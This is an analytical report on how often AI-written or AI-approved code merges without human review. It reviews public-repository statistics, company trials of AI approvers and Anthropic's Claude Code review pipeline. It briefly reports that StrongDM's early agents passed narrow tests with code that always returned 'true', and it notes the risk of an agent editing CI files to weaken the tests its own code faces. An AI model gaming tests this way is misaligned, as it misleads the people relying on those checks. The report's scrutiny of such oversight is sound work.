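Amplifying's *Methodology* defines human review more strictly than most. A pull request counts as human-reviewed only if it has a reviewer who is neither its author nor a bot. Silent approvals should therefore count, which improves on the method of Duma and colleagues. But developers who read and merge their own agent's work under their own name don't count as reviewers. The headline rate also covers only "significant" repositories, which belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars. Ten stars is a low bar that a student project could meet with stars from classmates.

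Amplifying takes up to 120 pull requests per agent, however much people use that agent, and combines those from significant repositories. The two samples are therefore not random draws from all such pull requests, and the rise of 10.2 points depends on which agents are in the index. If the samples were random, the rise would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 19 points, which would be barely enough to show an increase and would leave its size uncertain.

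The list of agents changed between the two periods. In the second, Amplifying added ZCode, which had a human reviewer on 13.3% of its pull requests, and withheld the rate for Jules, Google's agent, because its sample was too concentrated. Five agents appear in both periods with an ordinary 30-day sample: Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code, Devin and Codex. The unweighted average share of their pull requests without a human reviewer rose from 44.1% in the first period to 48.3% in the second. Human review became less common for Cursor, Devin and Codex and more common for Copilot and Claude Code. Each agent's rate may rest on very few cases, since Amplifying will publish one from as few as ten significant pull requests.

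For most agents, the 120 pull requests came from 120 different repositories, so no busy project can dominate the results. ZCode is again the exception, with 120 pull requests from only 68 repositories. This design gives a repository with one agent change a month the same weight as one with hundreds, so the figures describe projects better than code.

I don't think two samples of this size, taken ten weeks apart and covering different agents, are enough to show a trend. Amplifying doesn't consistently describe one either. Its August report, Amplifying (2026), says that most merged agent work still passes a human, but the next sentence puts the share with a human reviewer at 45.5%. The claim would have fitted the earlier sample, where that share was 55.7%.

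The rise also does not refute the fall that Agarwal and colleagues report. Their 14% and Amplifying's 54.5% may describe fairly similar behaviour. If launchers count as reviewers in the first figure but not the second, the 40.1% of pull requests that only a launcher examined would roughly cover the gap. The periods and repositories differ, so this reconciliation is rough, but it does not require anyone's habits to have changed.

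### Agent changes that carry no label

All these counts leave out agents that nobody can see. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) measured part of what is missing by studying infrastructure as code, files that describe servers, networks and access permissions so that a program can set them up. Merging a change to such a file can open a network connection or start a costly server once the program applies it. Some production changes therefore go through pull requests, where branch protection can apply to them.

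Barrak and colleagues sorted 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026. They called an agent "disclosed" if it had opened the pull request from its own account or left a signature in the request's description or other metadata. This method, which is roughly AIDev's, found 10,779 agent pull requests. They then searched every commit (a saved set of edits within a pull request) in the rest for traces such as a line naming an agent as co-author, and found another 27,842, which they call "silent". The usual method therefore misses at least 2.6 agent pull requests for every one it finds. This is a minimum because neither group includes pull requests from agents that left no trace even in the commits.

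Disclosed agent pull requests stayed between about 700 and 1,300 a month after June 2025, while silent ones kept growing and have outnumbered them since November 2025. In May 2026, agents opened 8,057 of about 35,400 infrastructure pull requests, counting both disclosed and silent ones.

The earlier counts leave out silent pull requests, so there are more unreviewed agent changes than anyone has counted. Including them could raise or lower the share without review, because projects may treat silent and disclosed pull requests differently. Projects merged 87.4% of silent pull requests, 76.3% of disclosed ones and 78.9% of people's. Within the same repository, both kinds of agent pull request were merged less often than people's, by 4 percentage points for silent ones and 10.4 for disclosed ones. Developers who submit an agent's code under their own name may have checked it first, or reviewers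 may be harder on code that they know an agent wrote. Barrak and colleagues compare merge rates, not review rates, so we can't say which group gets more review.

Silent agents also contaminate the human baseline. Suppose the true share of changes with no human review is *h* for people and *a* for agents, and a fraction *c* of the supposedly human sample is really agents' work. The sample will then show a share of (1 − *c*)*h* + *ca*, and the gap between agents and people will appear as (1 − *c*)(*a* − *h*). In the infrastructure data, *c* was 12.3% after ordinary bots were removed, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.8.

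This rough estimate assumes that people review silent and disclosed agents alike. Contamination makes agents and people look more similar than they are, but at this level it can't explain the near-equality that Duma and colleagues found, because correcting for it would only widen their gap from 0.7 points to 0.8. Their data end in July 2025, when silent agents were still rare, at least in infrastructure code. Contamination will be worse if the comparison is repeated on 2026 data.

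Other trackers also miss agent changes. Amplifying can detect no public signal from 13 of the 35 agents it follows. Teams can turn attribution off, and a squash merge, which combines a pull request's commits into one, removes it. Some changes never go through a pull request, so researchers who sample new pull requests will never see them. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that Zed, which makes a code editor, turned off pull requests for its Delta repository, where 33 people had committed 570 changes by mid-September 2026.

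### What carries over to private firms

A missing review in a public repository usually doesn't mean that an agent was granted the right to merge on its own. A solo maintainer who merges an agent's fix without reading it has still made the decision to merge. To count grants, a researcher would need to find merged agent changes that no person had approved or merged by hand. That count would still miss agents that merge with their owner's credentials, because GitHub would record the owner as the person who merged.

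Many of these projects have also recorded no decision about agents. Gao and colleagues read contribution guides, templates and similar documents from 145 repositories, chosen because the text mentioned agents, and found guidance on using agents in only 19. Written rules are uncommon among the best-known projects too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

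Human review should be more common at private firms than in these projects. A firm with twenty engineers has someone who can review a change. It may also have auditors, and customers who leave when a bad change breaks the checkout page. A bad change to a hobbyist's project does much less harm.

Amplifying's figures give this some support. In May and June, 60% of Cursor's merged pull requests across all repositories had a human reviewer, compared with 87.5% in significant repositories. The shares for Devin were 18.3% and 41.7%. Every agent except Amazon Q Developer showed the same pattern. Review seems to become more common as projects become more like organisations, so companies with private code presumably review even more. That is an extrapolation, though, and a start-up whose founders write everything with agents may behave much more like a solo maintainer.

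Review records also mean something different inside a firm. In public projects, people can look at a change without leaving a trace, so the data understate how often people look at changes. If a firm requires an approval for every merge, its records overstate review, because they show a human reviewer even on changes that someone approved within seconds.

One figure comes from inside companies rather than public repositories. Faros AI, which sells analytics for software teams, used data from 22,000 developers to compare each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption. It reported a 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without any review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* repeats the percentage without giving a starting level, so the rise could be from about 3% of merges to 4%, or from about 30% to 40%.

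## Company trials of merging without a human reviewer

Several software companies have published figures on letting AI approve changes to their private code. Most built their own approvers in the first half of 2026, before GitHub let Copilot's approvals count, and nearly all report success. Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, gives the most detail.

### How Vercel sorted its changes

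Vercel ran its trial in its largest monorepo, a single repository that holds several products, including its marketing site, sign-up flow and customer dashboards. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) explain in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that a person used to approve all of the 400 or more weekly pull requests. Changes took an average of 29 hours to go from ready for review to merged. Over half of the approvals came with no comment, and 18% came in under five minutes. Claims that reviewers barely look at changes are seldom backed by figures like these, but an approval without comment can also come from a reviewer who read carefully and found no problems.

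Vercel's replacement starts with a classifier built on Gemini, Google's language model. It reads each pull request's title, description and changed lines, then quotes the lines that bear on risk and gives a reason before labeling the change HIGH or LOW risk. It should label changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure HIGH, and changes to styling, tests, documentation, refactoring and features that are still switched off LOW.

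Two rules override the model. A pull request that touches 100 or more files is always HIGH, and a person must review any change to a path with a code owner. Otherwise, Vercel's agent submits an approval that satisfies branch protection when the label is LOW.

The model therefore judges what a change touches, and Phamous and colleagues don't describe a separate step where it has to look for bugs. It would probably rate the online shop's postcode fix LOW, even if the fix was botched and rejected every postcode.

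The classifier also gets some risk labels wrong. Vercel tuned it to flag too many changes rather than too few, because an unnecessary review does less harm than a dangerous change that nobody reviews. It labels 93% of data integrity changes and 92% of security changes HIGH. The other 7% and 8% are labelled LOW and could merge without a reviewer unless a hard rule caught them.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases:

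1. The classifier labelled every pull request, but the labels had no effect. The team spent about three weeks rewriting the prompt until the labels were accurate enough.
2. Vercel's agent posted each label and its reason as a comment, and engineers could mark it as incorrect.
3. The agent began approving LOW changes. HIGH changes got a warning and still needed a person, and authors could ask for a review of anything.

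Vercel also decided in advance to end the trial if the revert rate passed 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if deployment rollbacks passed 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against the idea. Setting such limits beforehand is good practice, but the revert limit was loose. Vercel ended up reverting about 0.2% of its low-risk changes, so reverts among them could have risen tenfold without reaching the limit.

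### No reverts in 671

In the third phase, 671 low-risk pull requests merged without a human reviewer, and Vercel reverted none of them. People reviewed another 513 low-risk pull requests, and Vercel reverted two of those (0.39%). Phamous and colleagues correctly conclude that skipping review made no measurable difference, but a trial of this size could only have detected a large difference.

None of the 671 unreviewed changes were reverted, so the 95% confidence interval for their true revert rate runs from zero to about 0.6%. Two of the 513 reviewed changes were reverted, which gives an interval of roughly 0.1% to 1.4%. These results would be unsurprising whether review halved the revert rate or had no effect. If all 1,184 low-risk changes had been equally likely to need reverting, the chance of both reverts falling in the reviewed group would have been (513/1,184) × (512/1,183), or about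 19%. If unreviewed changes had a true revert rate of 0.3%, Vercel would still have had about a 13% chance of seeing no reverts in 671 changes.

The upper bound on the revert rate is more useful than the comparison. If a firm can undo a bad change in minutes and knows that its revert rate is under 1%, Vercel's own safety threshold, it may not care whether review would have lowered the rate from 0.5% to 0.2%.

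But that bound applies to changes whose authors were content to skip review. Vercel let authors request a review rather than assigning reviews at random, and 43% of low-risk changes got one. Developers presumably want a second opinion on the changes that worry them, so the unreviewed group probably contains the ones they were surest about. The trial therefore tested optional review, and abolishing review for the same class of change might have worse results.

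Reverts are also a narrow measure of harm. An engineer who finds a small bug will often fix it in a new pull request and leave the old one in place. A security flaw can go unnoticed for years, whereas Vercel's 1,184 low-risk changes probably represent only a few weeks of work at over 400 pull requests a week. Engineers also don't revert a change because too few colleagues know about it. *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices*, by an engineer at the monitoring software vendor Honeycomb, points out that code review both catches bugs and spreads an understanding of what is changing, and that a firm which automates the bug-catching needs another way to spread that understanding.

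After Vercel let AI approve some changes, human reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours, down from 24.7, and the share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. These results support the idea that human review can shift to the changes where it matters more. However, the agent also posts a warning on every high-risk change, which may prompt reviewers to write about security, and Vercel could post those warnings without letting AI approve anything. The share of high-risk changes that people rubber-stamped barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%. The only rollback involving an incident was of a change that the classifier had marked HIGH and a person had approved.

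### What the 58% counts

The 58% in the title is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account. If 43% of low-risk changes still got a human review, at most 57% of all changes can have gone without one, and only if every change was low-risk. The 58% may come from a later period or be a share of low-risk changes only.

The figure also includes changes that people wrote. Phamous and colleagues don't break it down by author, so it measures how often an AI approval was enough, not how often an agent's own code was merged without a person reading it. It is also unclear who performs the merge. They write that the agent "reviews and merges" these changes, but the step they describe is an approval, and they also mention that engineers now merge more in the evenings.

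### Intercom's two percentages

Intercom, which makes customer service software, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that agents drive over 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases, and that an AI system approves over 19% with no human reviewer. Vercel does not clearly report either figure. A merged change at Intercom reaches production in 12 minutes on average, so approving a change is close to deciding to deploy it.

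The approver works differently from Vercel's. Separate agents check whether a change's description is sound, whether the code matches it, whether the logic is correct and whether the change is safe. In a test on old pull requests, the system objected to a one-line edit to on-screen text. The engineers assumed the objection was wrong, then found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. The system refuses to approve large changes, and any engineer can ask for a human review.

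If 93% of Intercom's pull requests were agent-driven and 19% were AI-approved, then between 12% and 19% were both agent-driven and approved without human review. The share would be as low as 12% only if the AI approver had approved all of the 7% that were human-driven. That seems unlikely, so the true figure is probably nearer 19%.

Intercom counts 497 "fully autonomous" pull requests in the first four weeks of its wider rollout. Claude wrote these, and the approval system reviewed, approved and shipped them. Intercom doesn't give the total number of pull requests for those weeks. It still expects the engineer who ships a change to watch it go live and be ready to roll it back, but it doesn't explain how this works when no engineer wrote or approved the change.

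### Why the revert rates don't compare approvers

Intercom reverted AI-authored code about a tenth as often as human-authored code. The rates were 0.53% for AI and 5.39% for humans on the backend, the part of the system that users don't see, and 0.22% and 2.00% on the frontend.

The company presents these figures as evidence for its approval system, but they group changes by who wrote them rather than who approved them. Agents drive at least 93% of changes and AI approves only about 19%, so if all the figures cover the same period, people must have approved around four-fifths of the agent-driven changes. The low revert rate for AI-authored code therefore mostly reflects code that a person approved. The direct evidence on AI approval is a pilot of just over 100 pull requests with no reverts, which is consistent with a true revert rate of up to about 3.7%.

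A comparison by approver would have its own problem, because the AI gets the easier changes. Suppose the shop's AI system approves 500 simple changes, while its engineers approve 100 simple ones and 400 difficult ones. Suppose also that 0.2% of simple changes and 4% of difficult ones go wrong, whoever approves them. The shop would expect to revert one of the AI's 500 changes and about 16 of the engineers' 500. The AI would look sixteen times safer even though the choice of approver made no difference. This is confounding by risk, because the rule that decides who approves a change also selects for how likely it is to fail. A comparison by author can be confounded in the same way if people now write by hand mainly the changes that are hard for agents.

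A fair test would take only the changes that qualify for AI approval and send a random half of them to human reviewers. A firm would need about 5,800 changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. Collecting that many would take Vercel more than six months, even if every change in its monorepo qualified.

Intercom's other evidence is weaker. Downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled, but the company was also reorganising its engineering around AI during that time, and downtime depends partly on how fast people roll back changes. Intercom also says that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused a past outage. But people had presumably approved nearly all the harmless changes too, so this shows only that human review is fallible.

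### Smaller trials, and the person who still merges

*How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes a trial at Ona, which sells tools for running coding agents. Ona's agent can approve changes of under 1,000 lines that don't touch any of five sensitive areas: data-format definitions shared between services, database migrations, infrastructure and CI settings, authentication and authorisation, and audit logging or monitoring.

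A person always clicks the merge button, and Stark treats that click as the human approval for audit purposes. But he says engineers now merge straight away because they still have the change in mind, which suggests that many are merging their own work, possibly without anyone else having looked at it.

The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes. The four-week total of merged pull requests written by people rose from 1,316 to 4,149. The reported tripling of weekly deployments isn't separate evidence, since both deployment figures are the merge totals divided by four. Stark gives no figures for reverts or incidents, so his account doesn't show whether approval stayed safe as it got faster.

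In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports that AI approves over 60% of pull requests at Customer.io, which makes software for sending marketing messages. He counts more than 500 AI-approved changes over three months, with no production incidents. If both figures cover the same period, the company handled about 830 pull requests, roughly as many as Vercel's monorepo handles in two weeks. Having no incidents is also a weaker standard than having no reverts, because most bad changes never cause an incident.

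In *Code review bottlenecks*, Wang (2026) describes how Assembled, a maker of customer support software, has Codex and Claude Code review each change separately before a third agent applies the approval policy. He calls the results observational and says the period was too short to be conclusive. He also found that engineers shaped their pull requests to suit the policy. This often helped, because they added test evidence and split up large changes, but the company also watched for people gaming the policy.

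At Rewind, a backup company, about 40% of pull requests qualified for AI approval after one week of live use. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, warns that the figure is high because many of these pull requests only update the version number of an internal library. Dependabot users were already merging similar changes automatically years ago. Rewind requires a person to merge anything that an agent wrote.

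| Company | Share approved by AI | Reported failures | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer.io | Over 60% of pull requests | No incidents in 500+ AI-approved changes | Review changes above the AI's risk limit |
| Assembled | 43% of merges, in the three weeks after launch | Reverts steady at 0.8% of all pull requests | Review risky and most large changes |
| Rewind | About 40% of pull requests | No reverts or incidents linked to AI approval | Review risky changes and merge all agent-written ones |
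| Ona | Not given | Not given | Review risky changes and merge everything |

The percentages in the table measure different things. Because of Rewind's rule, its 40% includes no cases of an agent merging its own work. Intercom's figure is much lower, at 19%, but it includes many changes that an agent wrote and no person approved.

Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* describes a system at a security firm in which AI approves low-risk changes and people review all of them weekly, after the merge. This is more thorough than the sampling Clinton described at Anthropic, but a bad change could be live for several days before anyone reads it. The weekly review also gives the firm a human judgement on every change the AI approved, which most of these firms lack, though the account doesn't include the number of mistakes found.

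### Honeycomb kept its reviewers and had more incidents

At Honeycomb, AI approves nothing on its own. The company set out to double its engineers' productivity, following Intercom's example, and merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* also reports that incidents rose from an average of 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. That last figure is 2.9 times the 2024 average, while pull requests were at about 2.5 times their earlier level.

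Honeycomb concludes that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes, and reports no spectacular failure caused by AI. A firm that had introduced AI approval over the same months might have blamed it for the extra incidents. Most of the success reports give rates per change, but a firm with a steady revert rate per change can still give its customers many more days with problems if it makes many more changes. Intercom is an exception because it reports a fall in downtime. This doesn't contradict Honeycomb's rise in incidents, since a company can have more incidents and less downtime if each incident is short.

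Although the company counted no AI approvals, it does let an agent write changes on its own. Once someone assigns a task to its "autobot", the agent works with no person in the session. It accounted for 70 merges in four weeks of June, or 8.4% of the total, and people still review its work. One Honeycomb team responded to the review bottleneck by adding an earlier human review, in which colleagues look at the plan and the prompt before the agent writes any code.

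Honeycomb says it has no AI approvals yet because it first wants fast tests, good production monitoring and written rules that a reviewing agent can check. It also argues that the same 19% would mean something quite different at a company that simply switched on automatic approval for short changes.

### Cloudflare's bot can approve, but people still review

Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, has an AI code reviewer that could easily be mistaken for the largest of these grants. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), it covered 48,095 merge requests in 5,169 repositories between 10 March and 9 April 2026. Up to seven specialised agents examine a change, and a coordinating agent then approves it in GitLab, withdraws an earlier approval, or blocks the merge. The system favours approval, so a single warning in an otherwise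 clean change won't block the merge.

However, Cloudflare states that the system "isn't a replacement for human code review, at least not yet". The weaknesses it lists include judging architecture, spotting effects on other systems and catching bugs that depend on timing. The company doesn't report whether the bot's approval counts towards a required number of approvals, or how many changes merged without a person's approval, so the 48,095 can't be included in a count of unreviewed merges.

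Cloudflare has clearly given its AI the power to stop a change, though a human reviewer can force an approval by commenting "break glass". People did so 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests. The low figure suggests that the bot seldom blocked anything engineers badly wanted to ship, though they may also have found it easier to satisfy the bot than to overrule it.

### A team that forbids review, and a team that missed it

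A team at StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to other systems, goes much further than Vercel or Intercom. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) lists the team's rules, including "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, founded the team with two colleagues in July 2025.

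The team replaced review with testing that is hard for the agents to cheat. Its early agents passed narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". The team now writes "scenarios" that describe what users should be able to do, and often stores them outside the codebase. A language model judges how many runs would satisfy the user. The agents run the scenarios against imitations of services such as Slack and Okta, so the team can test failures that would be dangerous on the real ones.

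In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) recounts visiting the team in October 2025, when its three members already had working demonstrations. He was impressed by the imitated services but surprised that anyone would build security software from unreviewed code. He also doubted the economics, since McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models. Stanford Law School's commentary on the case, *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), argues that the approach inverts how we assign responsibility for software and that regulation isn't ready for it.

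McCarthy's account confirms that a team inside an established company has dropped human review on principle. It doesn't show that StrongDM did so for all its products, and it contains no figures for defects, reverts or incidents. It also doesn't explain who decides when the finished software goes to customers.

None of these companies reports withdrawing AI approval after trying it. The nearest thing to a negative account is *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, by a developer at the software consultancy Atomic Object. It describes a client's team that made an AI tool's approval sufficient to merge. The team agreed to keep requesting human reviews for riskier changes, share pull requests so others could see them, and invest in automated tests.

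Atomic Object's follow-up, *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment*, reports that most of these habits lapsed within weeks as pressure to deliver grew. The AI reviewer was fairly good at finding bugs, but it approved working code without suggesting better approaches, and the developers gradually lost track of what their colleagues were doing. The author has since left the team and doesn't say that the policy was reversed. A smaller team that shares an office has managed better with optional review.

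This is one person's recollection, with no measurements, but it bears on Vercel's result. Authors at Vercel could still ask for a review, and 43% of low-risk changes in the trial got one. If that habit fades as it did at Atomic Object's client, the unreviewed changes will include ones that would once have worried their authors, and the trial's clean record does not cover those.

### What success stories can say about prevalence

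Seven of these companies let an AI system give the only approving review on some changes: Vercel, Intercom, Ona, Customer.io, Assembled, Rewind and Mirage. Their accounts show that the practice is used in products with paying customers, and that several of the firms consider it acceptable and say their auditors or compliance staff agree. The accounts can't show how common the practice is, because nobody knows how many firms considered it, tried it or dropped it without publishing anything.

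Selective publication can make ordinary results look excellent. Suppose 100 companies each let AI approve 500 changes, and the true revert rate is 0.3% at all of them. About 22 would see no reverts by luck alone. If only those 22 published their results, readers would find 22 accurate, independent reports of a perfect record.

The real reports aren't fully independent either. North credits Intercom with publishing the approach that Rewind built on, and Honeycomb followed Intercom's productivity programme. Vercel and Ona sell AI tools for developers, so reporting a successful trial also promotes their products.

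Data pooled from many companies look less impressive. Honeycomb cites a study by DX, a firm that measures developers' productivity, in which AI use rose by 65% across roughly 400 companies but pull requests by only about 8%. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites the Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, which show an 861% increase in code churn, the amount of code rewritten or thrown away. Neither figure measures how well AI approval works, but both suggest that the companies reporting success aren't typical.

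Selective publication probably makes the outcomes look better than they are, but AI approval could be either more or less common than the reports suggest. A bank or a hospital supplier that let AI approve changes would have good reason not to advertise it, and a small start-up might never think it worth a blog post.

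## AI developers' accounts of their own pipelines

Anthropic has published several accounts of how it reviews and merges its code. An AI developer can use new models before its customers do, so its practices may indicate what other firms will do next. But Anthropic also sells the tools these accounts describe, and we can infer little from its practices about those of OpenAI, Google or Meta.

The most detailed account comes from the team that makes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *How the Claude Code team does code review* (15 October 2026), Osmani, Lunt and Wang report that Claude writes about 90% of the team's code and that machines now do most of the code reading too. The team wants most of its pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, and with no increase in reverts or incidents.

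### How a change gets into Claude Code

Most of the review happens before anyone opens a pull request. Claude runs the tests and builds the program, and a second agent reads the changed lines without having seen the first one's conversation. The pull request then has to pass four checks:

1. CI runs the required tests and builds the product.
2. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and only findings with enough votes appear as comments.
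3. A separate automated review looks for security problems.
4. A classifier reads the change and decides how many people must approve it.

A failed test or an open finding from either review blocks the merge. This is stricter than the Code Review product Anthropic sells, whose findings don't block merges by default. According to a summary of the post by the Japanese technology site @IT, someone can clear a finding by fixing the code or closing the discussion with a reason.

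The change then goes through a merge queue. New behaviour usually goes first to Anthropic's employees, behind a flag, which is a switch that turns code on or off without a new release. Outside users get it later, through a "latest" channel and then a slower "stable" one. The author and an engineer on call watch for problems and can quickly turn off a flag.

Anthropic's employees use Claude Code in their daily work and will run into many of its bugs before customers do. An online shop would struggle to copy this, because its staff seldom buy anything through its checkout page. Any success Anthropic has with AI approval may therefore depend partly on a safeguard that other firms lack.

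### Zero, one or two approvals

The classifier puts each change in one of three risk tiers, which @IT sets out with examples:

| Risk tier | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features, additions controlled by a flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the auto-updater and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) | One |
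| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can flag a change for human review even when the tier doesn't require it. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's critique of the process, points out that some files, including billing code and CI files, always need a human approver. The CI files matter because an agent that could edit them freely could weaken the tests its own code has to pass. An agent's approval never counts as human approval.

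The shop's postcode fix would be an ordinary product change and need one person's approval. But if its author added the new postcode check alongside the old one and put it behind a flag, the change might qualify as low-risk and merge on automated checks alone. The decision to switch the flag on would then be the one that affected shoppers. That decision comes after the merge, so a count of merge approvals would not include it.

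The Claude Code team gradually stopped requiring human approval for some of its code. Willison (2026) interviewed team members Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar in July for *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Wu said that people reviewed everything at first. The team then looked for files where the AI reviewer was catching "100% of the issues" and stopped requiring human review of them. By July, Claude was fully reviewing changes to the product's "outer layers", while code owners still read every change to its core. Wu said reaching that point took more than six months.

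But a perfect record on one group of files may be based on very few bugs. If the files had five known bugs and the reviewer caught all five, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would start at about 48%. The record also leaves out undiscovered bugs.

The key number missing from the October post is the share of changes in each tier. Without it, nobody outside Anthropic can tell what share of changes go through without human approval. The team's stated goal isn't enough to work it out. If 60 of every 100 pull requests involved at most one person, the team would meet its goal whether all 60 were medium-risk changes that Claude opened and one developer approved, or low-risk changes that no person approved.

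The team probably knows the answer, since it tracks the median number of human approvals per pull request. A median of zero would mean that at least half of its pull requests merge without human approval.

According to @IT, the Anthropic team has no mechanism yet that tightens the approval rules when reverts or incidents rise, and the engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval. For now, the author of a change and that week's on-call engineer watch the dashboards, so someone has to notice a problem and decide to act. Vercel, by contrast, decided in advance which limits would end its trial.

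### More merges and a lower revert rate

The October post also reports that the team's merges more than doubled from June to September and that the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. Anthropic later cited these unaudited figures for Claude Ship.

Both figures are relative, so the revert rate might have fallen from 5% to under 3% or from 0.5% to under 0.3%. A firm deciding whether to copy Anthropic would want to know which. The number of reverts can also rise while the rate falls. If merges exactly doubled and the rate fell by exactly 40%, there were 20% more reverts, because 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The rate would have had to fall by half for the number to stay the same.

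The mix of changes may also have shifted. For example, a team might merge 1,000 changes a month and revert 20 of them, or 2%. If its agents then clear a backlog of spelling corrections, adding 1,100 changes that never need reverting, the team reverts 20 of 2,100 changes, or just under 1%. Its output has roughly doubled and its revert rate has roughly halved, but its difficult code is no more reliable than before.

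On a more favourable reading, the mix of changes stayed the same and the team made each change considerably safer while working twice as fast. But the automated reviewer, which the team was also improving, might account for some of the gain.

Volume has grown even faster elsewhere in the company. Osmani, Lunt and Wang report that engineers and agents landed about 2,500 changes a day in Anthropic's monorepo in May and more than 30,000 in September. At five minutes per change, reviewing a day's changes would have taken 26 people working eight hours each in May and more than 310 in September. Keeping up with that rate would require either a large staff of full-time reviewers or some way of choosing which changes to skip.

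The figure of 40% fewer reverts covers only the Claude Code team's code, which has its own repository. The 30,000 changes merged each day are in Anthropic's monorepo, so the revert figure doesn't apply to them.

### Fifty rounds in one night

The process relies on the AI reviewer, so the team tests the reviewer daily on past pull requests that caused incidents or needed reverting. Engineers who know the code first confirm what each bug was and where it was. The team also reruns the whole test set whenever it changes the reviewer's instructions, tools or model.

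The reviewer also needs a stopping point. An agent tends to act on every comment, including trivial ones a human author would ignore, and each new edit triggers another review. One pull request for an internal tool went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a single night. The team traced the lines that the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59% had been there since the first review, so the reviewer was mostly finding old bugs a few at a time.

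The team then changed the rules for repeat reviews. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. @IT gives the results:

| Internal pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passed after one round | 65% | 78% |
| Needed five or more rounds | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Average reviews before passing | 2.08 | 1.32 |

These numbers show that reviews now finish sooner, but not that the reviewer catches more bugs, because it could get the same results by not reporting old ones. The team seems aware of this, since it tracks the share of known bugs caught as well as the number of rounds, and gives catching bugs top priority.

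If the reviewer in the overnight episode was still finding bugs that had been there from the start after dozens of rounds, it had missed them in its first review. A low-risk change that passes its first review may have the same kind of bugs, and no person has to read it.

One answer is to use several reviewers, as Anthropic does. Clinton writes that each reviewing agent has a narrow task and that the agents "do not share biases and blindspots". paddo disputes this because they all run on Claude. In his own benchmarks, a model that fails a test tends to fail it on every run, so he expects five copies of Claude to share any weakness.

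He therefore has a model from another developer review code after Claude has reviewed it. His logs from 20 September to 27 October contained 51 of these second reviews. In 45 of them the second model found at least one confirmed bug, and in 29 it found a serious one. The serious bugs included a refund that the program counted twice and a flaw that let one user read another's files.

As paddo admits, this evidence is rough. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug were of one large pull request. Some commits landed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs may have been introduced after the first. Claude also judged which of the other models' findings were real.

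Paddo also didn't compare the second model with a second review by Claude. Anthropic's overnight pull request suggests that another review can find many old bugs even when the reviewer stays the same, so some of what paddo credits to a different model may come from reviewing twice. Still, a second model costs little to add and would guard against any weakness that all of Anthropic's reviewers share.

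Clinton cites two other figures in support of automated review. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, though Anthropic published the same two percentages in March, so this is probably not a new measurement. He also estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. This estimate is a good argument for adding AI review to an existing review process, but a weaker one for removing people, because it leaves out the bugs that people catch and Claude would miss.

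### Merged by an agent, approved by a person

Clinton's account covers the whole company and can sound more radical than the October post. He writes that Claude writes about 80% of merged code, and that the internal version of Claude Tag merges more than half of all code. Colleagues can give Claude Tag, a Slack agent, tasks in a shared channel or tell it to watch for bug reports and propose fixes. In July, Wu told Willison that Claude Tag "lands" 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests.

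It is tempting to read these figures as the share of code that no person approved. But merging and approving are separate acts, and either a person or an agent can perform the merge:

| | A person approved the change | No person approved the change |
|---|---|---|
| A person merged it | Ordinary human review | The developer relied on an AI approval, or on none |
| An agent merged it | The agent finished what a person had allowed | The agent used a grant |

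Claude Tag's share includes both boxes in the bottom row, but only the right-hand box involves a grant of write rights without human review. If a developer reads Claude Tag's fix, approves it and lets the agent complete the merge, the change counts towards Clinton's "more than half" even though a person reviewed it in the usual way. The figures may not even show that Claude Tag performed the merges, because engineers often talk of "landing" a change when they mean getting it written and accepted. Claude Tag may have opened these pull requests while a person or GitHub's auto-merge merged them.

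An anecdote that Wu told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, also leaves unclear whether a human approved an agent's change. She had not got round to an issue, so a teammate's Claude fixed it for her. She found out only when her own Claude detected that the other one "had already landed a change", but her teammate might have approved it.

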